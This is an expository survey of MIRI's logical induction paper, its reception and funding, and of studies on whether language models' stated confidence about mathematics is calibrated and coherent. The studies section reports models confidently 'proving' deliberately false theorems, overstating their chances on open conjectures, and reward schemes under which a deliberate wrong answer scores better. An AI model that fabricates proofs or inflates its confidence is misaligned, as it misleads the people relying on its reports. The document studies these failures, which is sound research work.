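Yuan wrote about the paper on the *n-Category Café*, a blog where mathematicians and philosophers discuss each other's subjects. Yuan was excited by the result and hoped that more mathematicians would take it up. Yuan also hoped, speculatively, that it would explain the role of informal probabilistic arguments, such as Boklan and Conway's case that there are no Fermat primes (primes of the form 2^(2ⁿ) + 1) beyond the five known.

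The philosopher David Corfield wanted to know where a mathematician's confidence in a conjecture comes from. His example was the Poincaré conjecture, which concerns three-dimensional shapes. Experts were undecided about it until William Thurston proposed a much broader conjecture that included it, and found evidence for the broader conjecture in cases with no direct bearing on Poincaré's. Experts then came to believe both. Corfield thought analogies like this were central to mathematical judgement, and that the paper offered very little on them.

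The mathematician Mike Shulman asked whether a logical inductor could detect analogies. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the paper's authors, replied that in a sense it could. If a program can quickly list two sequences of hard statements, perhaps one about knots and one about prime numbers, the nth statements in each may usually be both true or both false. A trader could then profit if the prices of matching statements stayed apart without good reason. Those prices therefore come together, except where the inductor can tell that the two statements differ in truth value.

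Shulman found this interesting, "at least philosophically", but doubted that many real analogies come as two matching lists. Benson-Tilsen agreed and offered a more general argument. If mathematicians make their creative leaps by a procedure that a program could run in polynomial time, then some trader uses that procedure, and the inductor's prices must eventually become at least as accurate as the mathematicians' guesses. This is a strong claim to get from the criterion, but like the criterion's other guarantees, it doesn't specify when the prices will become that accurate. It also doesn't identify the procedure, which is what Corfield wanted to know.

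Yuan replied to Corfield that how people use analogies is mostly a matter for cognitive science, while the paper is about how an ideal mathematician with limited computing power ought to reason.

Other commenters pointed to related research. Terence Tao mentioned a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to model logical uncertainty with a "Bayesian" version of complexity theory, though Tao added that it didn't yet have much of a rigorous framework. John Baez recommended economists' work on bounded rationality, which accounts for the effort that reasoning takes. Soares replied that logical induction might lead to a good theory of bounded rationality, and asked Baez where to push it. One reader suggested testing the method on programs that compute single digits of pi. Able mathematicians in the thread found the question worth their time, but none proposed using logical induction in their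 own research.

### What the 2016 reviewers read

The most thorough outside assessment of MIRI's work came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds research on risks from advanced AI. In 2016 it was considering a grant to MIRI of $1.5 million a year for two years. It asked MIRI for its most noteworthy recent results, and four of the five that MIRI sent concerned logical uncertainty. Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei took part in the assessment as technical advisers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, its programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

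Logical induction was one of the five results but went through little of this process. While Open Philanthropy was commissioning the outside reviews, MIRI hadn't yet written it up and wanted it kept confidential. Only Dewey and Christiano saw a presentation of it and reviewed it. The reviews in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) therefore don't assess logical induction. Two of the three papers led up to it. *Inductive Coherence* dealt with logical relations between claims, and *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* dealt with learning frequencies when the answers may arrive very late.

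The first outside reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* liked the general area but not the approach. The reviewer objected that the algorithm's running time was doubly exponential, and strongly suspected that no program could determine how close an early estimate was to its final value. The reviewer also asked whether the final value would be a useful probability for a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor disprove. All three objections also apply to logical induction.

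A second outside reviewer was "not extremely impressed" and wanted natural examples where the algorithm gave sensible probabilities and earlier algorithms didn't. Logical induction partly meets this request, because one algorithm now handles both the digits of pi and the logical relations between claims.

One of Open Philanthropy's own advisers questioned the relevance of *Inductive Coherence* to safety. A reasoner could satisfy the paper's condition and still be certain of something it hadn't proved, as long as more computation would eventually correct it. The adviser wanted to know whether a fixed system was behaving reasonably now, and gave the example of Q-learning, a popular method for training programs by reward, which tends to overestimate how good a situation is. Researchers had found a variant that corrects this and also improved the performance of modern systems. The adviser rated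 the paper somewhere between not especially relevant and less promising than usual.

The paper on delayed answers got worse reviews. One reviewer found gaps in its main proof but thought them fixable, and Jessica Taylor, a co-author, posted clarifications. Another reviewer wrote that its conclusions added very little to what people already knew. A reviewer also asked why the paper hadn't used the standard method, which gives more weight to forecasters with better records.

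Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, explained that this standard method fails on an example in the paper. Suppose each toss of a fair coin decides a long run of outcomes. After a toss of heads, a forecaster who always predicts heads is right throughout the run, so the method gives that forecaster almost all the weight, even though the next toss is equally likely to be heads or tails. The method fails because many of the answers that arrive late can depend on one fact, yet it counts each as a separate piece of evidence.

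Soares otherwise conceded that neither paper was particularly compelling on its own, and wrote that their interest lay in how badly the two simple algorithms combined. Before seeing any reviews, Soares had put the chance of a good outside review at 20 per cent for *Inductive Coherence* and 8 per cent for the other paper. On speed, Soares disagreed about the standard of comparison, arguing that a doubly exponential algorithm is progress compared with Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which is uncomputable.

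### From $500,000 to $3.75 million

Open Philanthropy concluded in 2016 that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on its theoretical agenda. It compared the work under review to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor would produce in one to three years. Its advisers generally doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for safety. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

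Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year despite what it called strong reservations. Its reasons had little to do with the papers. MIRI had been early to describe the alignment problem, its approach was unlike anybody else's, and it had devoted a lot of staff time to the review. Open Philanthropy was also unsure of its own judgement, because few people were clearly qualified to assess the work. MIRI considered logical induction more impressive than its older results, but Open Philanthropy reserved judgement until it could read a finished paper.

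In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year. This was two and a half times the earlier annual rate and not far below the $1.5 million a year it had declined to give in 2016. It said it made the decision largely because it had received "a very positive review" of logical induction from a machine learning researcher, and because it had made more grants in the field and so worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement.

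Open Philanthropy didn't name the reviewer, but described someone interested in AI safety whom at least one of its close advisers and the machine learning community generally considered outstanding. It had previously found nobody of similar standing who was similarly excited about MIRI's technical work. The grant was the largest MIRI had received, and MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* links the funder's better opinion of its research to the logical induction paper.

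The grant is good evidence that the paper changed an important funder's mind, but the change was limited. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of the value of MIRI's research, and Dewey published an assessment of that research in the same year. Open Philanthropy now saw a "much more robust" case that the research had a nontrivial chance of proving extremely valuable. A funder can reasonably support research for that reason without thinking that logical induction had solved its problem or that anyone would use it. The published summary doesn't give the reviewer's reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewer admired the mathematics, expected applications, or both.

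### Publication and academic uptake

Garrabrant and colleagues posted the full paper to the preprint server arXiv on 12 September 2016 and last revised it on 7 December 2020, in a fifth version. Nine days after the first posting, they also put it in the *Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity*, an archive for complexity theorists. It is the only report there with the keyword "logical uncertainty", though authors choose their own keywords and others may have worked on similar questions under different names.

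Critch (2016), another of the paper's five authors, presented the work at the University of Pennsylvania's logic and computation seminar in November. Cambridge University's talks list includes a session on Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm.

MIRI said in October 2016 that it was submitting the paper for publication. In 2017, Garrabrant and colleagues published a shorter, 15-page version in the peer-reviewed proceedings of Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge, a conference for people from several disciplines who study reasoning and knowledge. MIRI (2017) announced the presentation in its August newsletter. MIRI's page for the full paper still describes it as a preprint.

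Few philosophers seem to have taken up logical induction. Corfield responded to the paper at once, but he was critical and wanted something else from it. In *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability*, Hosni and Landes (2023) discuss how logicians have extended de Finetti's betting argument to logics in which a sentence can be partly true, and to bets that may never be resolved. The second extension assumes that a bet pays out when its sentence follows logically from the information received, however long the proof might be. Logical induction also descends from de Finetti's argument and removes this assumption, yet their sections on coherence and betting don't mention it. Hosni and Landes chose a handful of examples and didn't claim to be comprehensive, so the omission is only weak evidence of neglect.

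In 2026, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz still treated logical omniscience as a problem that needed a better model. Suppose someone points out that your opponent can checkmate you with a particular sequence of moves. In one sense you have learned nothing, because you already knew where each piece could go, but you hadn't combined those facts to see the checkmate. Schwarz argues that understanding this failure requires a model of how people store and retrieve information, and that discussions of logical omniscience often ignore these processes. Logical induction doesn't supply such a model. It assigns each sentence a probability and sets a standard that the probabilities must eventually meet, which would be more useful for judging an ideal chess player than for explaining why a real one missed the checkmate.

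Most of the theorists who extended the criterion were close to MIRI. Garrabrant worked there, and Abram Demski was about to join when the paper came out. Bensinger's newsletters describe Vanessa Kosoy as a MIRI associate. Paul Christiano, whose programme at ARC took a different approach, had long collaborated with MIRI. These ties don't make the theorems any worse, but they do make them weak evidence of interest from the wider academic world.

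### What MIRI did next

For a while the result led to much further work at MIRI. MIRI's October 2016 newsletter already lists four follow-up posts, including Garrabrant's on universal inductors and on whether inductors can trust their own limits. In the question session that month, MIRI's researchers reported that they could now write down models of agents that use logical inductors to predict the world. In some cases these agents learned sensible beliefs about their own actions, other agents' actions and how those actions affected the world.

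Critch's seminar slides from autumn 2016 list three paths forward: improving the theory, using it to ask new questions about alignment, and pursuing other approaches to alignment. Critch expected some convergence, because a note on the slide says the other approaches would also eventually have to deal with logical uncertainty, "implicitly or explicitly". A language model that has learned to assign probabilities to mathematical claims deals with logical uncertainty implicitly.

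Later newsletters list a post arguing that logical inductors playing a game against one another roughly converge to a correlated equilibrium, in which each player follows a shared signal and none can gain by ignoring it. By then logical induction was one of several topics at MIRI, and the same newsletters cover unrelated work, such as work on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one when people aim for it.

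In May 2016, four months before the logical induction paper appeared, MIRI also announced a second research agenda, on the safety of systems descended from current machine learning. Taylor, another co-author of the paper, led it, and MIRI split its research time between the two agendas. The paper's reception came later, so it can't have caused the split.

Soares described the new agenda as a natural result of hiring researchers with their own views, not as a change of strategy. Taylor argued that machine learning systems are easier to think about because they are concrete, and that safety work for the case where powerful AI came soon was more neglected because researchers would have had less time to do it. Bensinger added that heavy investment in AI research was shortening the time available, which led MIRI to give somewhat more attention to work that would be useful if advanced AI arrived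 early.

### Why the theory did not spread further

If people lost interest because they thought the problem solved, they could reasonably have thought so of the existence question, but hardly of the question of what to believe with limited computation. The proof answers the existence question for one precise standard, and Soares's remark about serious progress also gives this explanation some support. But "Logical Induction" calls its algorithm a partial solution, Soares played down the result within a month, and the first of Critch's paths was to improve the theory. Researchers also wrote four follow-up posts in the first few weeks, which they don't usually do when they believe a problem is finished.

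The evidence that people thought the theory unhelpful is stronger. Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted the relevance of MIRI's agenda before they had a paper on logical induction to read, and most of that doubt remained after a glowing review of the paper. But they were judging its value for AI safety, not its value to logicians or philosophers, so their scepticism explains why other safety researchers might have stayed away but not why philosophers responded so little.

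A shift of attention towards trained models also fits the record, and statements by Taylor and Bensinger directly support it. A shortage of money doesn't fit, at least at first. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI the $3.75 million grant a year after the paper, and partly because of it, as general support that MIRI was free to spend on theory.

Doubts about the result's usefulness are hard to separate from the appeal of trained models, because both depended on how people expected AI to be built. Replying to the reviewers, Soares accepted that by default people would probably not have a strong theoretical understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reasoned. But Soares thought aligning such systems without that understanding would be harder than Open Philanthropy's advisers expected. *MIRI update and fundraising case*, from the same autumn, gives this pessimism as one source of the disagreement.

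Soares also thought that basic research could influence which kind of advanced AI came first. If so, a theory of good reasoning might have been worth developing even though nobody could run it, because later designers could have built systems on its principles. By late 2026 the leading systems were trained language models, so logical induction has not had that influence so far. The advisers had judged that the agenda would be least useful if deep learning prevailed, as it now has, but they had not tested this forecast.

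## Experiments on whether language models' confidence tracks mathematical truth

The theorems about logical inductors don't cover trained language models, so the only way to find out how far to trust a model's confidence is to compare it with known answers. Researchers have done this many times for problems with an answer key but have barely started on open conjectures.

### Ways to read a model's confidence

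Suppose you want to know how confident a model is that 2³¹ − 1 is prime. You can ask whether it is and look up the probability the model computes for "yes" as the next word of its answer, ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or ask the question 100 times and count how often it answers "yes". The three figures might be 99, 90 and 75 per cent, even if each is measured correctly.

Answer probabilities can be a poor measure of a model's confidence, partly because current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning ends with "so the number is prime", the next word is almost certain to be "yes", whether or not the reasoning was sound. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) give this explanation for their poor results with answer probabilities in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Asking the same question repeatedly produces different lines of reasoning, which can reveal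 uncertainty that a single answer hides, but it won't expose a mistake the model makes every time. Models that are similarly accurate can also differ more widely in consistency. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had six models judge proofs that people had already graded. The smaller models were at most about 10 per cent less accurate than the leading ones, but up to about 25 per cent less consistent when they judged the same proof again.

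Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that the probabilities a model assigns to words are the wrong measure of its confidence. Their example is a biased coin, but the argument also applies to a distant digit of pi. The sensible probability that such a digit is below 6 is 60 per cent. Asked whether it is, a model that has learned only to imitate text will answer "yes" as often as writers do in similar passages, which depends on what people bother to write down. Such models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention the colour of a yellow one. A model that has learned to give correct answers should answer "yes" every time, because that is right most often, so its probability for "yes" should be close to 100 per cent. Neither kind of training aims to make that probability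 60 per cent. But if the model is asked for the probability itself, "60 per cent" is the correct answer, and training for correct answers pushes the model towards it.

On this view, much of the overconfidence that researchers have attributed to word probabilities is a category error, because nobody trained those probabilities to match the chance of being right. Wagner and Abend concede that stated percentages are often badly calibrated too, but they think better models can fix that, whereas the conflict over word probabilities is built into the training. The conference's abstract of *Express Your Doubts* calls stated probabilities "the only theoretically sound method", while the text dated May 2026 calls them "a" sound method. The weaker wording seems right. The argument shows that word probabilities needn't equal the chance of being correct, but they might still be higher for correct answers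 than for wrong ones, which experiments can test.

Word probabilities also depend on things unrelated to truth. A model may split its probability between "1/2" and "0.5", which are the same answer. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) measured certainty in five models and found that digits and symbols scored higher on average than words that carry meaning. It also found that the later pieces of a long word scored higher than the first. A page of formulas could therefore look more certain than a page of prose with the same argument.

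Studies that compare the methods disagree about which is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists one from 2023 in which stated percentages did better than probabilities estimated by sampling, one from 2024 in which word probabilities did better for less common questions, and another from 2024 in which agreement among repeated answers did better than stated percentages. It also shows that which method does best can depend on how they are compared, even for the same set of answers. Most of the experiments below use stated percentages.

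### What the scores reward

Suppose a model assigns 90 per cent confidence to each of 100 mathematical claims, and 72 of them are true. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 18 percentage points. When a model's confidence varies across claims, researchers group claims with similar confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of claims in its group. They call this average the expected calibration error, which is 0.18 in this example.

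The Brier score instead averages the squared error of each claim, so lower is better. A true claim at 90 per cent contributes (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01, and a false one contributes 0.9², or 0.81. With 72 true claims and 28 false ones, all at 90 per cent, the average is 0.234. If the model had given every claim 72 per cent, its calibration error would have been zero, but its Brier score would still have been 0.202 because it gave true and false claims the same confidence. A model that gave 100 per cent to the 72 true claims and zero to the 28 false ones would score 0.

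Calibration alone is therefore easy to achieve. If a list contains each claim along with its negation, a program that answers "50 per cent" to everything is perfectly calibrated, because exactly half the claims are true. Its probabilities for each claim and its negation even add up to 1, yet its answers don't indicate which claims are true. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about a model that always states its own average accuracy. A logical inductor can't keep doing this, because traders would exploit it.

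For this reason, researchers usually also report how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The standard measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Confidence unrelated to correctness scores 0.5, and perfect separation scores 1.

*TCSAlgBench* (2026) asked models for 398 proofs in research-level theoretical computer science, each with a confidence stated before an automatic verifier checked it. The verifier accepted only 2.3 per cent of the proofs from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at one effort setting, and the model's calibration error was 2 points, on a measure that gives extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had more proofs accepted, 10.8 per cent, but a much larger calibration error of 19.1 points. However, a model that gives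 nearly all its proofs very low confidence will be well calibrated if nearly all of them fail. As *TCSAlgBench* notes, Opus's low error therefore doesn't show that it could pick out its few good proofs.

### Calibration gained and lost, 2022–2023

The first studies were encouraging. According to Damani and colleagues, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained the language model GPT-3 in 2022 to state its confidence in its own answers, using its measured accuracy as the target. They used arithmetic questions, whose answers are easy to check. In the same year, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic showed models a proposed answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability they assigned to "true" as their confidence. The resulting paper was titled "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know".

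Companies then began to train models further on human ratings of their answers, and OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that this training had made the original model's calibration worse. Wagner and Abend's argument would lead us to expect this, since the extra training rewards good answers rather than accurate probabilities. Training on problems with checkable answers, the method behind current reasoning models, has the same weakness. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, so a lucky guess scores as much as a correct answer the model was certain of, and admitting ignorance scores nothing.

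### Paying for accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the reward to depend on both the model's answer and its stated confidence. The model gets one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that score and its confidence. If an answer has a 70 per cent chance of being right, stating 100 per cent confidence earns 0.40 points on average, while stating 70 per cent earns 0.49, the highest possible average for that answer.

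With the squared-error penalty, a model gains no advantage from deliberately giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of zero. That answer has no squared error, but it scores zero, while a calibrated answer with probability p of being right scores p² on average. A real attempt therefore always scores at least as well on average, and the most likely answer scores best. Other penalties lack this property. With the logarithmic penalty that statisticians often use, a calibrated answer with a 10 per cent chance of being right would score about −0.23 on average, so the deliberate mistake would be the better choice. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found related behaviour in training runs, where badly designed rewards made models less accurate, mostly on the harder questions.

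The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and 15,000 mathematics problems. The results below are averages over three collections of mathematics problems.

| Training | Correct answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| The same, with a second model judging the answers | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 |
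| Reward for correct answers and accurate confidence | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| The same, after practice on 500 written analyses of uncertainty | 72.2% | 0.08 | 0.78 |

The confidence of the model in the second row was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The model was right 73 per cent of the time with a gap of 26 points, which fits a model that reports near-certainty in every answer. Its AUROC of 0.47 means its confidence was, if anything, slightly higher for wrong answers. The new reward removed more than half the gap with almost no loss of correct answers. A separate model trained to judge the answers did as well or better, but running two models takes much more computation.

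The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On five sets of questions from outside mathematics, the calibration error was 0.25 with the new reward and 0.49 with the ordinary one. The variant in the last row had the lowest error, 0.18, but answered only 43.8 per cent of the questions correctly, fewer than the original model.

Damani and colleagues touch on logical uncertainty in a footnote. Once a model has written an answer, the answer is either right or wrong, so its objective probability is 1 or 0, but a predictor with limited information or computation can still be uncertain. Their proof that the reward works treats each answer as having a fixed chance of success. For an arithmetic problem, that chance can only be a frequency over problems that the model treats as similar. The Benford test also relies on frequencies within classes of similar claims, but the Benford paper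 specified which classes count. Training determines the language model's classes, and nobody can read them from the model.

Researchers can also train a small program, called a probe, to predict correctness from a model's internal values rather than its output. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tried this on Qwen3-8B, using mathematics problems unlike those in training. On the model without calibration training, the probe separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence taken from the output did (AUROC 0.894 against 0.752), and its calibration error was lower (0.083 against 0.270). The model evidently contained information about its own mistakes that its answers didn't show. After calibration training, the probe still separated right from wrong better (0.929 against 0.865), but stated confidence, once statistically adjusted, had a slightly smaller calibration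 error. *RL-ARC* (2026) looks for extra information in the reasoning, by rewarding confidence expressed there as well as at the end.

### Confidence before and after the work

The confidence a model states before attempting a problem is a forecast of whether the model can solve it, while the confidence stated afterwards is an estimate of whether a particular answer is correct. *CALIBER* (2026) therefore trains the two separately. The later estimate should be better, because an attempt reveals how hard the problem is. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two on 1,800 samples in each of several subjects and found that the later estimate was usually better. The improvement was modest in most subjects and largest in mathematics.

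But more reasoning can also create false certainty. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that on logic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6's calibration error rose from 0.341 before solving to 0.472 afterwards, and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. GPT-5.4's error on logic was 0.483 before it started, about what a model would get by claiming 98 per cent confidence and being right half the time. Both models were also poorly calibrated on mathematics but did better on TriviaQA, a set of factual quiz questions.

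These models are weaker than the best of late 2026, which are harder to test. *DirEAG* (2026) used moderate-sized models because the strongest ones may make too few mistakes on standard arithmetic problems for anyone to study their confidence in wrong answers. The research-level proofs in *TCSAlgBench* are hard enough to avoid this problem. At one effort setting, an automatic verifier accepted 15.6 per cent of the proofs by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the model's calibration error was 4.3 points. At the maximum setting, the verifier accepted 18.1 per cent, and the error was 10.8 points. Greater effort doesn't fully explain the worse calibration, because a lower setting had an error of 11.7 points. The verifier's acceptance also doesn't guarantee that a proof is correct.

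### Asking for proofs of false theorems

Another kind of experiment gives the model a false statement to prove and counts how often it claims to have a proof, rather than asking it for a percentage. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, made 504 such statements from problems in 2025 mathematics competitions. One original problem was to find all functions that satisfy a certain equation, and the altered version was to prove that a nonzero solution exists, although none does. A medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad checked every statement and removed those that were too obviously false.

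GPT-5 did best of the ten models but still "proved" 29 per cent of the false statements. DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst at 70.2 per cent, although it could solve almost half of the original problems, more than most of the others. For statements that needed a proof rather than a numerical answer, GPT-5 accepted 21.5 per cent of the false versions when it could solve the original problem and 47.7 per cent when it couldn't. It therefore erred more often where a user would most need a warning. Petrov and colleagues describe this pattern in all their models, but the two rates were nearly equal for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, at 42.4 and 43.2 per cent.

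*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, describes BrokenArXiv, a set of 87 false statements made from the abstracts of papers that appeared between February and April 2026. Some reverse the direction of an implication. Others restate a conjecture that the paper disproved, so they test beliefs about newly settled questions. A model passes if it recognises that the statement is false or admits that it can't prove it. GPT-5.5 passed 71.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.4 37.7 per cent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 16.2 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 4.5 per cent. The jump between two successive OpenAI models suggests that newer models could score very differently.

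These results may not measure belief. A model may have learned that people who ask for a proof want one, and supply it without estimating whether the theorem is true. *Euston* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026), a report written with the company FLock.io, gives figures that suggest this. On the same 61 false statements from BrokenArXiv, a small model based on DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 scored 14.55 per cent under the protocol that measures whether a model goes along with a false request, and 40.37 per cent under another that rewards the answer "false".

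Another weakness of a test with only false statements is that a model can get full marks by rejecting everything. Cheng and colleagues therefore built a balanced test of 200 true statements and 200 altered ones, paired so that the two differed in little except truth. The original model failed to finish with a verdict on 38 per cent of the statements, and 47.58 per cent of the verdicts it did give were right, no better than chance. After they trained it on about 3,000 other pairs, 63.91 per cent of its completed verdicts were right. On the test with only false statements, its score for answering "false" more than doubled, to 86.89 per cent. Part of that gain came from rejecting more statements in general, since the share of true statements it rejected also rose, from 38.5 to 51.5 per cent.

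The small model's verdicts did give a rough indication of when it was reliable. It gave different verdicts to the two statements in a pair 41 per cent of the time, and in those cases it picked the right one 84.1 per cent of the time. Its verdicts were therefore useful evidence of truth for these statements, whose answers were already known.

### Confidence about open conjectures

All these experiments used questions with known answers, which open conjectures lack. Anyone who asks a model for a probability about an open conjecture must first decide whether they mean the probability that the conjecture is true or the probability that the model will settle it. For Goldbach's conjecture, the first should be very high and the second very low.

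Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) studied the second in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* On 12 August 2026 they had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses calculus to study curved shapes. They asked it to choose problems that it estimated it had at least a 50 per cent chance of settling in one or two focused sessions, and to give a probability for each. The same model family then worked on them until 1 September, with access to the web, computer algebra and parallel copies of itself. The researchers later dropped 13 problems because eight had been solved before the forecasts, three weren't clear true-or-false questions, and the model had solved two only by using conditions missing from the wording.

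Of the remaining 87, the model expected to settle about 54 and settled 9, with proofs or counterexamples checked in Lean. (Some of the Lean proofs assume geometric facts that its library doesn't yet contain.)

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
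| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model's average forecast was 61.7 per cent, but it settled only 10.3 per cent of the problems. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by forecasting 50 per cent for every problem, or the roughly 0.093 by forecasting 10 per cent. The forecasts still ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model settled 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given 75 per cent or more, compared with 5 of the other 70. The forecasts would therefore have helped someone who had time for only a few of the problems choose which to work on.

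The request itself may have inflated the model's forecasts. If the model could identify only 30 problems it would probably solve, it would have to overrate another 70 to complete the list, and almost half of its forecasts were below 60 per cent. This can't fully explain the overconfidence, because the model was also much too confident about the eight problems it rated at 80 to 89 per cent. Khaitan and colleagues say that it repeatedly treated a plausible way of reducing a problem as a full proof. The one problem it rated at 90 per cent reduced to a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove.

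The evidence for the ranking result is weaker than the evidence for overconfidence. One argument settled two of the nine problems and another settled three, so there were only about six separate successes. The study covers one model and one field, and includes no forecasts below 50 per cent.

The right correction for the overconfidence depends on the problems, so treating every "60 per cent" as 10 won't always work. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, found that models could settle 147 of 492 open conjectures about number sequences, or 30 per cent, for at most $50 an attempt. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a success rate of 3 per cent at $300 an attempt on 68 open problems of Paul Erdős, chosen for their interest and difficulty. The models and budgets differed too, but a correction that worked for geometric analysis would probably fail badly on at least one of these collections.

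Very little published evidence bears on whether a model's confidence that an open conjecture is true can be trusted. The restated conjectures in BrokenArXiv come closest, but that test records whether a model attempts to prove them, not the probability it assigns to them. The reliability of a model's confidence on solvable problems is a doubtful guide to its reliability on open conjectures, because the training that improved it relied on thousands of problems with known answers.

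One could collect forecasts on open conjectures now and score them as mathematicians or machines settle each one. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) illustrates two difficulties with this plan: claimed solutions need reliable checking, and a conjecture's wording may not match its intended meaning. Jenne and colleagues gave OpenAI's models 200 conjectures drawn at random from recent papers, in up to three passes, each with a stronger model. The models produced 70 claimed counterexamples and 55 claimed proofs. When a fresh copy of the same model checked each claim, 84 per cent passed, but no expert has judged them. Some of the counterexamples were trivial objects, such as a graph with a single point, which whoever posed the conjecture had presumably meant to exclude. A forecaster who gave such a conjecture 95 per cent could be marked wrong even if the intended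 statement were true. Logical inductors avoid this problem because they assign probabilities to sentences in a formal language.

The other difficulty is that the conjectures settled first aren't typical. In the first pass, counterexamples outnumbered proofs by 49 to 33. In the third, among conjectures still open after two attempts, proofs outnumbered counterexamples by 11 to 6. If that pattern is real, false conjectures tend to be settled sooner, and a forecaster with well-calibrated probabilities for all 200 would look too optimistic while most of them remained open.

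## Tests of whether language models' probabilities fit together

Even while a conjecture is open, anyone can compare a model's confidence in it with the model's confidence in related claims. Suppose a model gives conjecture A a probability of 70 per cent, conjecture B 60 per cent, and "A and B" 20 per cent. If these probabilities are used as prices for shares that pay $1 if the claim is true, a bettor can sell a share in A for 70 cents and a share in B for 60 cents, then buy a share in "A and B" for 20 cents, netting $1.10 up front.

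| What is true | Bettor pays on A and B | Bettor collects on "A and B" | Bettor's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $2.00 | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| Only one | $1.00 | $0.00 | $0.10 |
| Neither | $0.00 | $0.00 | $1.10 |

The bettor gains at least 10 cents without needing an opinion on A or B. If A has a 30 per cent chance of being false and B a 40 per cent chance, the chance that at least one is false is at most 70 per cent, so "A and B" must have a probability of at least 30 per cent. The model's figure is 10 points below that minimum.

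This is a Dutch book that uses only logical relations the tester already knows, so a model can pass while giving 10 per cent to each possible value of a digit of pi that nobody has computed. Such tests are the closest experimental counterpart of the logical induction criterion, since both judge probabilities by what a bettor could win against them.

### Measuring a guaranteed gain

The bettor could trade 1,000 shares of each claim and gain at least $100, so the size of the gain is meaningful only if the bets are limited. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a study of language model agents, avoids this problem by considering only whether a Dutch book exists. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, divide the gain by the total number of shares traded. The example involves three shares, so the guaranteed gain is 3.3 cents per share.

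That figure is also the distance from the model's probabilities to the nearest coherent ones. Lowering A and B by 3.3 points each and raising "A and B" by 3.3 gives 66.7, 56.7 and 23.3 per cent, which just satisfy the laws of probability. Any other coherent set would differ from the model's probabilities by at least 3.3 points on at least one of the three claims. The two quantities are equal for every finite set of claims.

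*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) instead lets the price move against the bettor as the bettor trades, which keeps the gain finite. If a model gives a claim probability p and its negation probability q, the paper's measure of inconsistency is −2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)), which is zero when p and q add up to 1. The measure is about 0.01 for 50 and 60 per cent and about 0.057 for 89 and 1 per cent, though both sums are ten points away from 100. The second pair scores higher because 89 per cent for the claim implies 11 per cent for its negation, eleven times the figure the model gave.

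### Incoherent beliefs from consistent texts

*Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (Betz and Richardson 2023) reports that small language models trained from scratch on an artificial language had incoherent degrees of belief, even though each model's training texts were consistent. The language had 200 names and two relations, which work like "comes before" and "comes after", so the logical relations between all its sentences were known.

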